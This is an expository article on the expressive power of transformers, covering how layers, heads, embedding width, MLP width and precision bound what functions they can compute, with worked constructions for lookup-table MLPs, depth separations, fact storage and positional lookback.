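# The expressive power of small transformers and the depth and width they need

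## What is inside a transformer, and how is its size counted?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes an output for each position in the sequence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and it has since become the usual architecture of large language models. Its expressive power is the range of functions it can compute when its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, can take any values. That range depends on the network's size, which is measured by the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer, the length of the vectors, and the number of hidden units in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the small feed-forward networks inside each layer). Increasing one of these does not always make up for having too little of another.

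### Tokens and positions

The symbols are tokens, which for text are usually fragments of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that single letters make sequences very long, while whole words require a very large vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle new words. Fragments such as "ing" or "pre" avoid both problems. The vocabulary is the finite set of tokens the model accepts, and V is its size.

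A table with one entry per token turns each token into a vector of d real numbers. A sequence of N tokens becomes N vectors, x₁ to x_N, and each layer turns them into N new vectors of the same length.

The table gives a token the same vector at every position, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would yield the same three vectors in a different order, and attention alone is largely insensitive to order. The model adds to each vector a positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on the position i. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of i, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π. They also tried encodings learned in training and got nearly identical results. Theorists often prefer simpler encodings. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists some that contain just i, i/N or 1/i. The choice of encoding affects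 how easily a head can pick out the token a fixed number of positions back.

### One attention head

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each head has its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and with them it computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, scaled down by the square root of their length d_k:

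sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d_k

The scaling is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradient through the next step almost zero.

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so position i must not receive anything from later positions. A causal mask ensures this by setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j is greater than i. The softmax function then converts the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix W_O:

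αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

headᵢ = W_O (αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ)

A layer runs H heads in parallel. The original paper concatenates their results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to giving each head its own W_O and adding the outputs. They also note that W_Q and W_K determine which positions a head copies from, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies and in what form.

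H single-head layers in a row can do the work of one layer with H heads. For this reason, *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of transformers with hand-set weights, defines attention with a single head. Replacing heads with layers in this way multiplies the depth by H, so a claim that "one layer is enough" means little without the number of heads in that layer.

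### The MLP and the residual sum

After attention comes the MLP. It acts on each position separately, with the same weights at every position:

MLP(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ has m rows and d columns, so it turns a vector of d numbers into m hidden units. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and W₂ maps the m units back to d numbers. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the MLP could compute only a linear function plus a constant.

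Neither step overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its result to it:

yᵢ = xᵢ + (the sum of the H head outputs at i)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. People who set weights by hand rely heavily on this. Yang and colleagues write that each layer in such constructions typically writes only to coordinates that still hold zero, so the network resembles a short program that sets every variable once. The embedding dimension is then the number of coordinates available for variables.

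Real models also rescale the vectors around each step, which is called layer normalisation. Many theoretical constructions leave it out, and so do the formulas above. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each vector into V scores, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Theorists who need only a yes-or-no answer usually compute one number from the last vector and count a positive value as yes.

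### The seven quantities

| Symbol | What it counts | In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L | layers, each an attention step and an MLP step (depth) | 6 in the encoder, 6 in the decoder |
| d | numbers in the vector at each position (embedding dimension) | 512 |
| H | heads in one layer | 8 |
| m | hidden units in one MLP (MLP width) | 2,048 |
| N | tokens in the sequence | varies with the sentence |
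| V | tokens in the vocabulary | about 37,000 |
| p | bits for each stored number (precision) | depends on the number format |

That model had two stacks of layers, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most language models have only a decoder, but a much deeper one. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers.

Papers on transformer expressivity define "width" differently. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines it as d, the length of the residual vector. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the larger of d and d_k, and keeps the MLP's hidden size as a separate quantity. In work on ordinary feed-forward networks, width usually means the number of hidden units, m. A transformer's MLP uses its m hidden units only while computing its output at one position, and the next layer receives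 only d numbers per position.

In practice, m scales with d. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives m = 4d as typical, and the base model follows that ratio. Even so, the total number of MLP units grows with depth while d stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 times as many MLP units as the residual stream has dimensions. The 2024 lecture chapter *Transformers* notes that theoretical constructions ignore the ratio and use as many or as few hidden units as the construction requires. A theorem about "narrow" transformers may therefore keep d very small while m becomes very large.

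The two also differ in how many weights they add. With the usual choice H · d_k = d, the parameter count from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gives 4d² + 2dm weights per layer, plus a few thousand biases. At the base model's sizes, attention has about 1 million weights and the MLP has 2.1 million. Doubling m adds 2.1 million weights to a layer, while doubling d with m still at 2,048 adds 5.2 million.

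Some results depend on the precision p. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over N positions, so that each weight is 1/N. If p is fixed, 1/N rounds to zero once the sequence is long enough, and the head outputs zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a constant number of bits limits a transformer to the power of constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, even if d grows polynomially with the input length. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. Exact real numbers give the model too much power, because a single one can hold unlimited information. The common compromise is to let p grow like log N, or about 20 bits for a million tokens.

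### What "can express" means

A transformer of a given size can express a function if some setting of its weights makes it compute that function. This definition doesn't involve training. Researchers usually prove such results by choosing the weights by hand, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, may never find them. For example, Strobl and colleagues describe both a construction with softmax attention that computes parity, meaning it decides whether a bit string has an odd number of 1s, and experiments in which transformers failed to learn this task on strings of 2 to 50 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise notes that its theorem on regular languages overestimates what transformers learn in practice. Impossibility results apply more directly to training, because if no setting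 of the weights computes a function, no training method can find one.

Positive results also differ in how closely the network matches its target. ReLU networks compute some functions exactly. For example, the smaller of two numbers x and y is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y), which takes three hidden units. But a ReLU network's output is continuous, so it can only approximate a test such as "is x greater than 0?", whose answer jumps from 0 to 1. The output has to rise from 0 to 1 over some short interval, with intermediate values inside it. If no input falls in that interval, which can often be arranged when the inputs encode discrete tokens, the test is exact on every input that occurs.

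In soft attention, the softmax gives every visible position some weight, however low its score. Many proofs use hard attention instead, which puts all the weight on the highest score. Its versions treat ties differently: leftmost-hard attention takes the first of the tied positions, rightmost-hard takes the last, and average-hard divides the weight equally among them. How ties are handled changes what the model can compute. With average-hard attention, a head can give all positions the same score and so obtain the fraction of 1s in a bit string, which is enough to decide whether 1s are the majority. Transformers with leftmost-hard attention cannot decide that for strings of every length. Average-hard attention is probably a better idealisation than leftmost-hard, since there is some evidence that trained models behave roughly like it.

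Soft attention can imitate hard attention if the scores are far enough apart. If one of 1,000 positions has score 1 and the rest have score 0, the softmax gives the top position less than 0.3% of the weight. Multiplying the query matrix by 10 widens the gap between the scores to 10 and raises that share to about 96%. With a million positions, the same matrix gives the top position only about 2%, because so many small weights add up, and a factor of about 20 is needed to concentrate the weight there again. Soft attention becomes hard attention once the low weights are too small for p bits to represent and round to zero.

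In that example the weights had to change when the sequence got longer. Theorems also differ in this respect, with some giving one fixed set of weights that works at every length and others giving, for each maximum length N, a set that works up to N. Strobl and colleagues regard letting the weights depend on length as a stronger assumption than letting only the positional encoding depend on it. They regard letting d grow with length as stronger still, since the number of weights then grows too. In that last case the construction is a family of transformers, one for each length. Without limits on the family, its weights could simply store the answers for each length, even for problems that no computer program can solve. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer constructions whose weights a computer can work out quickly from N. Every real model has a maximum length, but that maximum keeps rising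 and now runs into the millions of tokens, so how fast a construction grows with N still matters.

Two results can appear to contradict each other when they assume different things about the transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists positional encodings, masking, layer normalisation, precision, the type of attention, and the numbers of layers and heads among the choices that change the results.

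### A running example

A small task makes the size question concrete. The tokens t₁, …, t_N are bits, so V = 2. At every position i the transformer must output

f(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₋₂)

where f is an arbitrary function with values 0 and 1, and tokens before the start of the sequence count as 0. This is a window function: its output depends only on the current token and a fixed number of tokens just before it. Three bits have 8 combinations, and f may assign either value to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. One of them returns 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1; it turns the sequence 1 1 0 1 0 0 into 1 0 0 0 1 1. The weights may differ from one f to another, but L, H, d and m have to suffice for all 256.

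An MLP alone cannot do this, however large m is, because the vector at position i initially contains nothing about the other tokens. Attention has to bring tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ₋₂ to position i and preserve their order. If a head returned only their average, it would give ½ for both 0 followed by 1 and 1 followed by 0, and no MLP could distinguish the two cases.

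## How wide must an MLP be to compute any function of its input?

Suppose attention has already placed the three bits tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ₋₂ side by side in the vector at position i. An MLP with eight hidden units can then compute any of the 256 functions of those bits. More generally, an MLP can compute any function of n bits with 2ⁿ hidden units, and for most functions it cannot be very much smaller.

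### One hidden unit for each input

Yang and colleagues construct the MLP as a lookup table, with one hidden unit for each possible input. The unit for a given pattern has weight +1 on every bit that is 1 in the pattern and −1 on every bit that is 0, and its bias is 1 minus the number of 1s in the pattern. If the input equals the pattern, the unit's sum is exactly 1. Each bit that differs lowers the sum by 1, so on any other input the sum is zero or negative and the ReLU returns 0. The unit's output weight is the value of f on that pattern.

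For three-bit parity, with a, b and c standing for the three bits, the full network is:

| Pattern (a b c) | Hidden unit | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | ReLU(c − a − b) | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | ReLU(b − a − c) | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | ReLU(b + c − a − 1) | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | ReLU(a − b − c) | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | ReLU(a + c − b − 1) | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | ReLU(a + b − c − 1) | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | ReLU(a + b + c − 2) | 1 |

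On the input 1 1 0, the eight sums before the ReLU are −1, −2, 0, −1, 0, −1, 1 and 0. Only the unit for 1 1 0 fires. Its output weight is 0, so the network outputs 0, which is correct because the input has an even number of 1s. To compute any other of the 256 functions, we only need to change the last column.

Many functions need less than the full table. Units with output weight 0 do nothing, so four units are enough for this one. Parity also has a shortcut, because it depends only on the sum s = a + b + c:

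parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

This takes three units, and the same pattern gives the parity of n bits with n units instead of 2ⁿ.

The table extends to larger vocabularies. Each of the V tokens is represented as a one-hot vector, which has V entries, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere. For k tokens, the MLP receives kV numbers. The unit for a particular combination adds up the k entries that should be 1, subtracts k − 1, and applies the ReLU. It returns 1 if all k tokens match and 0 otherwise. The table needs one unit for each of the Vᵏ combinations. The original transformer has a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and 2,048 units in each MLP. With that vocabulary, the table needs about 1.37 billion units for two tokens and about 51 trillion for three.

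### Why no network does much better on every function

A counting argument limits what any cleverer design could achieve. A function of k tokens with values 0 and 1 assigns one of two values to each of Vᵏ inputs, so there are 2^(Vᵏ) such functions. A network with P parameters of p bits each has at most 2^(Pp) different settings, and each setting computes one function. If some setting has to exist for every function, then

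Pp ≥ Vᵏ

The lookup table meets this bound if we count only the weights that depend on f. The hidden weights are the same for every f, and each of the Vᵏ output weights is 0 or 1, so the output weights take exactly Vᵏ bits.

However, the bound is on the number of parameters, and an MLP with embedding dimension 512 has 1,024 weights per hidden unit. At 16 bits per weight, the bound allows as few as about 84,000 units for two tokens from the vocabulary of 37,000. The table uses 1.37 billion units because each unit serves a single input. A design that shares units among many inputs may be far narrower, but it must still store as many bits.

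The count doesn't depend on how the parameters are arranged. Spreading them over 100 layers gives no more possible settings than putting them in one, so extra depth cannot let a network compute an arbitrary function with fewer parameters than the count requires. Nor can it do so for most functions, because if Pp falls ten bits short of Vᵏ, the network can compute fewer than one function in a thousand. Depth can save parameters only on functions with structure that the layers can use.

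This does not change much if some errors are allowed. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, considered points labelled by coin flips and a network with P real-valued parameters in l layers. Once the number of points exceeds roughly P · l² times a logarithmic factor, it is very likely that every setting of the parameters gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong.

### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

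Because of its factor l², that theorem does not rule out smaller networks that are deep and have very precise parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a network with only about √S parameters can memorise S points, meaning that it can return the right label on every point, whatever the labels are. The points must be some minimum distance apart, as distinct bit strings are.

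Their network has three stages:

1. It projects the points onto a line, far enough apart that rounding down gives each one a different integer.
2. It divides the line into about √S blocks. For each block, the weights contain two very long integers, one made by writing the positions of all the block's points one after another, and the other made in the same way from their labels.
3. A long chain of narrow layers reads these integers a few binary digits at a time, compares each stored position with the input, and outputs the label that belongs to the match.

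The network is only 12 units wide, but it is about √S layers deep and each weight may need about √S bits. The total is still about S bits, as the counting bound requires. For a million inputs, that means roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, ignoring logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues also show that, with B bits per weight, about S/B parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Practical number formats have 16 or 32 bits, so the saving in parameters mostly disappears.

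Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, construct networks that memorize S points with width² × depth² proportional to S, for suitable choices of width and depth. They prove that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the points are not too close together. Since the number of parameters is roughly width² × depth, it is proportional to S divided by the depth, so deeper networks need fewer parameters. This advantage disappears if the points can be exponentially close, because width² × depth must then be at least proportional to S.

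A single transformer layer cannot use this trick because its MLP has only one hidden layer, but a stack of layers can. Yang and colleagues show that 2d extra hidden units let an MLP subtract its own input from the residual sum, leaving only the new output. L transformer layers whose heads output zero can then implement a plain network with L hidden layers of width at most d. For a single hidden layer, Yang and Yang cite a construction by Zhang and colleagues that fits S points in n dimensions with 2S + n parameters. It can use n weights to project the points onto a line, then a bias and an output weight for each point to draw a piecewise-linear curve through the labels.

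### Real-valued inputs

The vectors in a trained transformer contain weighted averages, so an MLP's input is n real numbers rather than n bits. A table cannot list the infinitely many possible inputs, so the usual aim is to approximate a function to within some error ε.

One hidden layer is enough for this if m can be as large as necessary. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) surveys the classical theorems. In 1989 Cybenko proved that, for any continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ and any ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of f everywhere on the cube. He assumed a continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. Hornik and colleagues proved the same result that year for sigmoidal activations that never decrease, and in 1991 Hornik extended it to any continuous activation that is bounded and not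 constant. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues proved that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial, so ReLU works. A polynomial activation of degree q fails because the network's output is then a polynomial of degree at most q, however large m is.

Cybenko proved his theorem by contradiction, and it gives no value for m. A direct construction shows how many units are enough. With one input, if f changes by at most C times the distance moved, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into C/ε equal pieces and give each piece a unit that switches on at its left end and adds the required jump. The resulting staircase stays within ε of f. With n inputs, we can divide the cube into cells of side δ, small enough that f hardly varies within a cell, and build a lookup table with cells in place of bit patterns. The ReLU version of this construction uses on the order of (1/δ)ⁿ units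 in two hidden layers. Ten inputs and cells of side 0.1 give 10 billion cells.

Smoothness reduces the exponent, but the number of units still grows exponentially with n. In a theorem of Kohler and Langer that Mukherjee and Talukdar reproduce, a network needs width proportional to Mⁿ to approximate functions with about s well-behaved derivatives to an error proportional to M^(−2s). The number of units for error ε therefore grows like ε^(−n/(2s)). In a deep version of the theorem, the width does not depend on M, but the depth is proportional to Mⁿ.

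Barron found in 1993 a class of functions that escapes this growth. Write f as a sum (strictly, an integral) of waves, where f̃(w) is the strength of the wave with frequency vector w. The Barron norm adds up these strengths, each multiplied by the length of its frequency vector:

‖f‖_B = ∫ ‖w‖ |f̃(w)| dw

If the norm ‖f‖_B is finite, then for every m there is a network with m + 1 sigmoidal units whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most 4r²‖f‖_B²/m. Its root-mean-square error is therefore at most 2r‖f‖_B/√m. With r and the norm both equal to 1, about 40,000 units are enough for an error of 0.01 in any number of dimensions, and halving the error takes four times as many. Random sampling would give the same rate, because a function with finite norm is an average over a large collection of possible units, and the average of m random draws from that collection has an error of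 about 1/√m.

The bound can still depend on the dimension through the norm. Parity is one of the easy cases. On n bits it equals ½ − ½ cos(πs), where s is the sum of the bits, so it is a constant plus a single wave, and its norm is only π√n/2. For 30 bits and a typical error of 0.1, Barron's bound gives about 220,000 units, compared with 1.07 billion in the table. The exact solution above needs only 30 units, so the bound can be very loose. Most functions of n bits must have norms that grow exponentially with n. Otherwise small networks would approximate them all, which Telgarsky's theorem on random labels rules out.

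Later papers use the name "Barron norm" for a related quantity defined directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two by calling the original the spectral norm. Wang and E use the newer norm in *Understanding the Expressive Power and Mechanisms of Transformer for Sequence Modeling* for transformers that compute a function of a few earlier tokens. Their error bound has separate terms for attention and the MLP, and the MLP term again falls as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

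Depth helps little on Barron's class when n is large. According to *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026), deep networks with P nonzero parameters reach an error of about P^(−1/2 − s/n) for functions of smoothness s, apart from logarithmic factors, and this rate is optimal. As n grows, the exponent approaches −1/2.

### A function on which depth wins

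There are functions for which a deep network is exponentially smaller than any shallow one. The simplest example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts from a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 elsewhere:

tent(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½))

Applying the tent to its own output gives a function with two peaks. As x goes from 0 to ½, the inner tent covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the composed function has one complete peak there, and it has another as x goes from ½ to 1. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so k applications produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks from 2k layers of at most two units each.

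A shallow network can produce far fewer linear pieces than a deep one of the same size, because adding functions creates far fewer pieces than composing them. If one piecewise-linear function has 5 pieces and another has 7, their sum has at most 12, while feeding one into the other can produce 35. Units in the same layer are only added together, while successive layers are composed. A ReLU network with l layers of m units therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Telgarsky takes 2ᵏ evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The sawtooth labels all of them correctly, but a network with l layers gets at least a sixth of them wrong unless it has more than 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units per layer. For k = 43, the deep network has 86 layers and at most 172 units, while a two-layer network needs more than 524,288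 units in each layer to get fewer than a sixth of the points wrong.

The memorisation trick also comes from this example. At each of these points, the sawtooth returns the last binary digit of the point's index. Vardi and colleagues adapted it to read digits out of their long integers.

Telgarsky later proved a more general version. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, but a network with at most k layers needs more than 2ᵏ units to approximate it. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves that, as the input dimension grows, two-layer networks need exponentially more units than three-layer networks to approximate certain functions, which are much less steep than the sawtooth.

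It is less clear how much of this applies to tokens. The sawtooth has slopes of 2ᵏ and depends on about k binary digits packed into one real number. If the network receives those digits as separate bits, the task is trivial because the answer is the last bit. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) notes that no comparable separation was known for threshold circuits, which are networks of on-off units with bits as inputs. The sawtooth proves that depth can make plain networks exponentially smaller, but it is weak evidence that language tasks contain such functions.

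### How many facts an MLP stores

Factual knowledge is perhaps the closest thing in a language model to an arbitrary function. A country's capital usually can't be inferred from its name, so the model has to store the pairs. In the theory, a fact links a key vector to one of a list of value vectors, and an MLP stores the fact if its output on the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other. With F keys and F possible values there are F^F assignments, so storing an arbitrary one takes F log₂ F bits. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as F log F.

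A table with one unit per key falls well short of this, since each unit has 2d weights. Recent constructions share units between keys. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built an MLP that first maps each key to a compressed version of its value and then expands it with a linear layer. For some sets of vectors, its size grows at the optimal rate. In their experiments, it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues, and its size scaled with the number of facts in the same way as the size of MLPs trained by gradient descent. The number of parameters needed in both constructed and trained MLPs depended strongly on how well the value vectors could be told apart.

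Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, simplified the design. They use a gated MLP, of the general kind found in many current language models, which multiplies two sets of hidden values together in place of applying a ReLU:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A and G are random matrices, and only B depends on the facts, much as only the output weights of the lookup table depend on f. The output is approximately the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the squared dot product of its key with the input. The matching key has a weight near 1, and the others contribute a small amount of interference. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, the correct value beats its rivals by a margin of at least

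1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as F log F is below some fixed fraction of md. One MLP can thus store a number of facts proportional to md / log(md), or about d / log(md) per hidden unit, where the table stores one.

A positive margin is enough when the MLP receives the exact key, but inside a transformer, attention mixes traces of other tokens into the key first. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a task in which a key sits among junk tokens and the model must output its value at a final query token. They trained the attention part, froze it, and inserted fact-storing MLPs of different widths. MLPs with barely positive margins stored every fact, but the complete model made errors until the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues likewise found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use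 them.

Trained models also show how many bits a parameter holds in practice. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on random token sequences, which can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. These measurements cover whole transformers, so the figure for an MLP alone may differ.

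Replacing p in the counting bound with such numbers gives a more realistic estimate of how many parameters an arbitrary function needs. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of two tokens from a vocabulary of 37,000 takes 1.37 billion bits to specify. Storing them would take about 380 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 1.7 billion at 0.8 bits. A function of three tokens would need 14 trillion parameters even at the higher rate.

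## How does attention look back a fixed number of tokens?

The lookup table in the previous section needs tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ₋₂ in the vector at position i. Two attention heads can fetch them, each writing its result to a separate coordinate. Each head has to find its target by its distance from i alone, which is called positional lookback.

### A score that peaks k tokens back

Suppose the vector at every position j contains the numbers 1, j and j². A head that looks back k tokens can then use

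query at i = (i − k, 1),  key at j = (2j, −j²)

Both are linear functions of the three features, so W_Q and W_K can produce them. The score is

sᵢⱼ = 2(i − k)j − j² = (i − k)² − (j − (i − k))²

The first term on the right is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The second is minus the squared distance between j and the target. The score therefore has a single peak at j = i − k, and the two neighbouring positions score 1 less. For i = 7 and k = 2, positions 1 to 7 score 9, 16, 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21.

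With hard attention, the head looks back exactly k tokens, and the same weights work at every length. But the first k positions have no token k places back, so there the head attends to position 1 instead. Putting k padding tokens with value 0 in front of the sequence solves this.

If only the previous token is needed, simpler features are enough. Yang and colleagues give a construction whose only positional feature is (−1)ʲ. One head scores all even positions higher, another scores all odd positions higher, and in each head rightmost-hard attention picks the last of the tied positions. When i is odd, the last even position is i − 1, so the MLP keeps the first head's result, and when i is even it keeps the second head's. The task is easier still if the mask also hides the current token, because the previous token is then the last one visible and any score that increases with j selects it.

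### Smaller and larger position codes

More generally, we can give each position j a code vector pⱼ and use pᵢ₋ₖ as the query at position i. The score pᵢ₋ₖ · pⱼ should then be highest at j = i − k. Codes that do this use anywhere from two to N numbers per position.

One-hot position codes need N numbers, one for each position. To look back k tokens, W_Q only has to shift the 1 by k places, so that the target position scores 1 and every other position scores 0.

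Random codes are shorter. Each code consists of m numbers, each set to +1/√m or −1/√m by coin flip. The dot product of a code with itself is 1, while two different codes have a dot product near 0 if m is large. Yang and colleagues note that m only has to grow like log N, where N is the number of positions. By a standard bound on coin flips, about 450 numbers are enough to keep all dot products between different codes below ¼ for 1,024 positions, and about 890 are enough for a million. But when m is smaller than N, no linear map turns every random code pᵢ exactly into pᵢ₋ₖ, so the positional encoding also has to supply pᵢ₋ₖ for each k that a head uses.

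The layer-norm hash represents position j with four numbers, whatever the input length. It applies layer normalisation to (j, 1, −j, −1), which rescales this vector to a fixed norm without changing its direction. Every j gives a different direction, so the dot product of two hashes is highest when they belong to the same position. The hash can also be computed from 1 and 1/j, since (1, 1/j) points in the same direction as (j, 1). However, the normalisation must act on these four coordinates alone, while standard transformers normalise the whole activation vector.

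Two numbers are enough if the positions are points on a circle:

pⱼ = (cos jθ, sin jθ),  with θ = 2π/N

The score is then cos((i − k − j)θ), which peaks at j = i − k. The query is also easy to compute, because moving k positions back means rotating the point by the angle −kθ:

cos((i − k)θ) = cos(kθ) · cos(iθ) + sin(kθ) · sin(iθ)

sin((i − k)θ) = −sin(kθ) · cos(iθ) + cos(kθ) · sin(iθ)

The factors cos(kθ) and sin(kθ) depend on k but not on i, so a single 2 × 2 matrix turns the code of any position i into the code of position i − k. The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding uses many such circles with different speeds, and a W_Q with one rotation for each circle shifts the whole code back by k. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines partly for this reason.

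### What soft attention costs

All these codes give an exact lookback with hard attention. With soft attention, the error depends on the score gap γ, the difference between the highest and next-highest scores. Yang and colleagues cite a lemma that bounds the total difference between the hard and soft weights by 2N·e^(−γ). When the values are bits, the retrieved number is off by at most that amount.

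An error of ¼ is small enough for the MLP to round the result to the right bit, using two hidden units. To get there, we can multiply W_Q by a factor c, which widens the gap to cγ. Setting 2N·e^(−cγ) equal to ¼ gives

c = log(8N) / γ

For N = 1,024, log(8N) is about 9.01. The codes differ enormously in the factor they need:

| Position code | Numbers per position | Smallest gap at N = 1,024 | Factor needed |
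|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,024 | 1 | 9 |
| Random, products below ¼ | about 450 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 1, j and j² | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | 0.0000000000018 | 5 trillion |
| One circle | 2 | 0.00002 | 480,000 |
| 32 circles with different speeds | 64 | 1.08 | 8 |

The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every other position had the second-highest score. With quadratic scores, the weight at distance D from the target is proportional to e^(−cD²), so distant positions get almost no weight. A factor of 3 gives the target about 91% of the weight, however long the sequence is. The same calculation lowers the factor for the circle to about 160,000, but it still grows like N².

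This growth is unavoidable on a circle. Among N points on a circle, some neighbours are at most 2π/N apart, so their scores differ by at most about 20/N². The gap can be larger in more dimensions. For codes of unit length in d dimensions, the best possible score gap shrinks roughly like N^(−2/(d−1)), which is 1/N in three dimensions and 1/√N in five. It stops shrinking only when d grows like log N.

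The quadratic code achieves a gap of 1 in three dimensions by using large numbers. At j = 1,024, j² is 1,048,576, and the head must distinguish scores of that size when they differ by only 1, which takes about 20 bits. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, the largest number is 65,504, so j² overflows at j = 256. In 32-bit format, j² is exact up to j = 4,096. Dividing the keys by N² would keep the numbers small but shrink the gap to 1/N², so the head would still need about 20 bits. A short position code therefore requires a model that can handle large scores and distinguish them precisely.

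Using 32 circles, which takes 64 dimensions, avoids this. The fastest circle turns by 1 radian per token, which separates neighbours well, but on its own it would fail over longer distances. After 44 tokens it has made almost exactly seven turns, and the cosine is back at 0.9998. After 710 tokens it has made almost exactly 113 turns, and the cosine is only about two parts in a billion below its peak. The slower circles have not completed whole turns at those distances, so they rule out the false matches.

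A transformer with fixed weights and bounded attention scores cannot keep its attention focused at every input length. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) lists the ways around this. The model can scale its scores with the input length, round small attention weights to zero, use unbounded position features, or use a form of layer normalisation that can amplify arbitrarily small differences. Otherwise, the margin between "yes" and "no" shrinks as the input grows.

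### Learned and rotary encodings

GPT-2 has a learned position vector for each of 1,024 positions and none beyond them. Training could in principle produce any of the codes above, so an exact offset is possible within that range. The last vector seems to be poorly trained, however. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that when the query comes from position 1,024, the part of the score that compares positions is almost flat, unlike at the four positions before it. They suspect this is because the model was never trained to predict a 1,025th token.

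In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu trained a single attention layer with two-dimensional embeddings to copy the next-to-last of four tokens. The layer failed until it had learned position vectors, and then it did the task only approximately. Training moved the target's position vector to the opposite side from the other three. Longer contexts and larger vocabularies made the task harder, and more dimensions made it easier.

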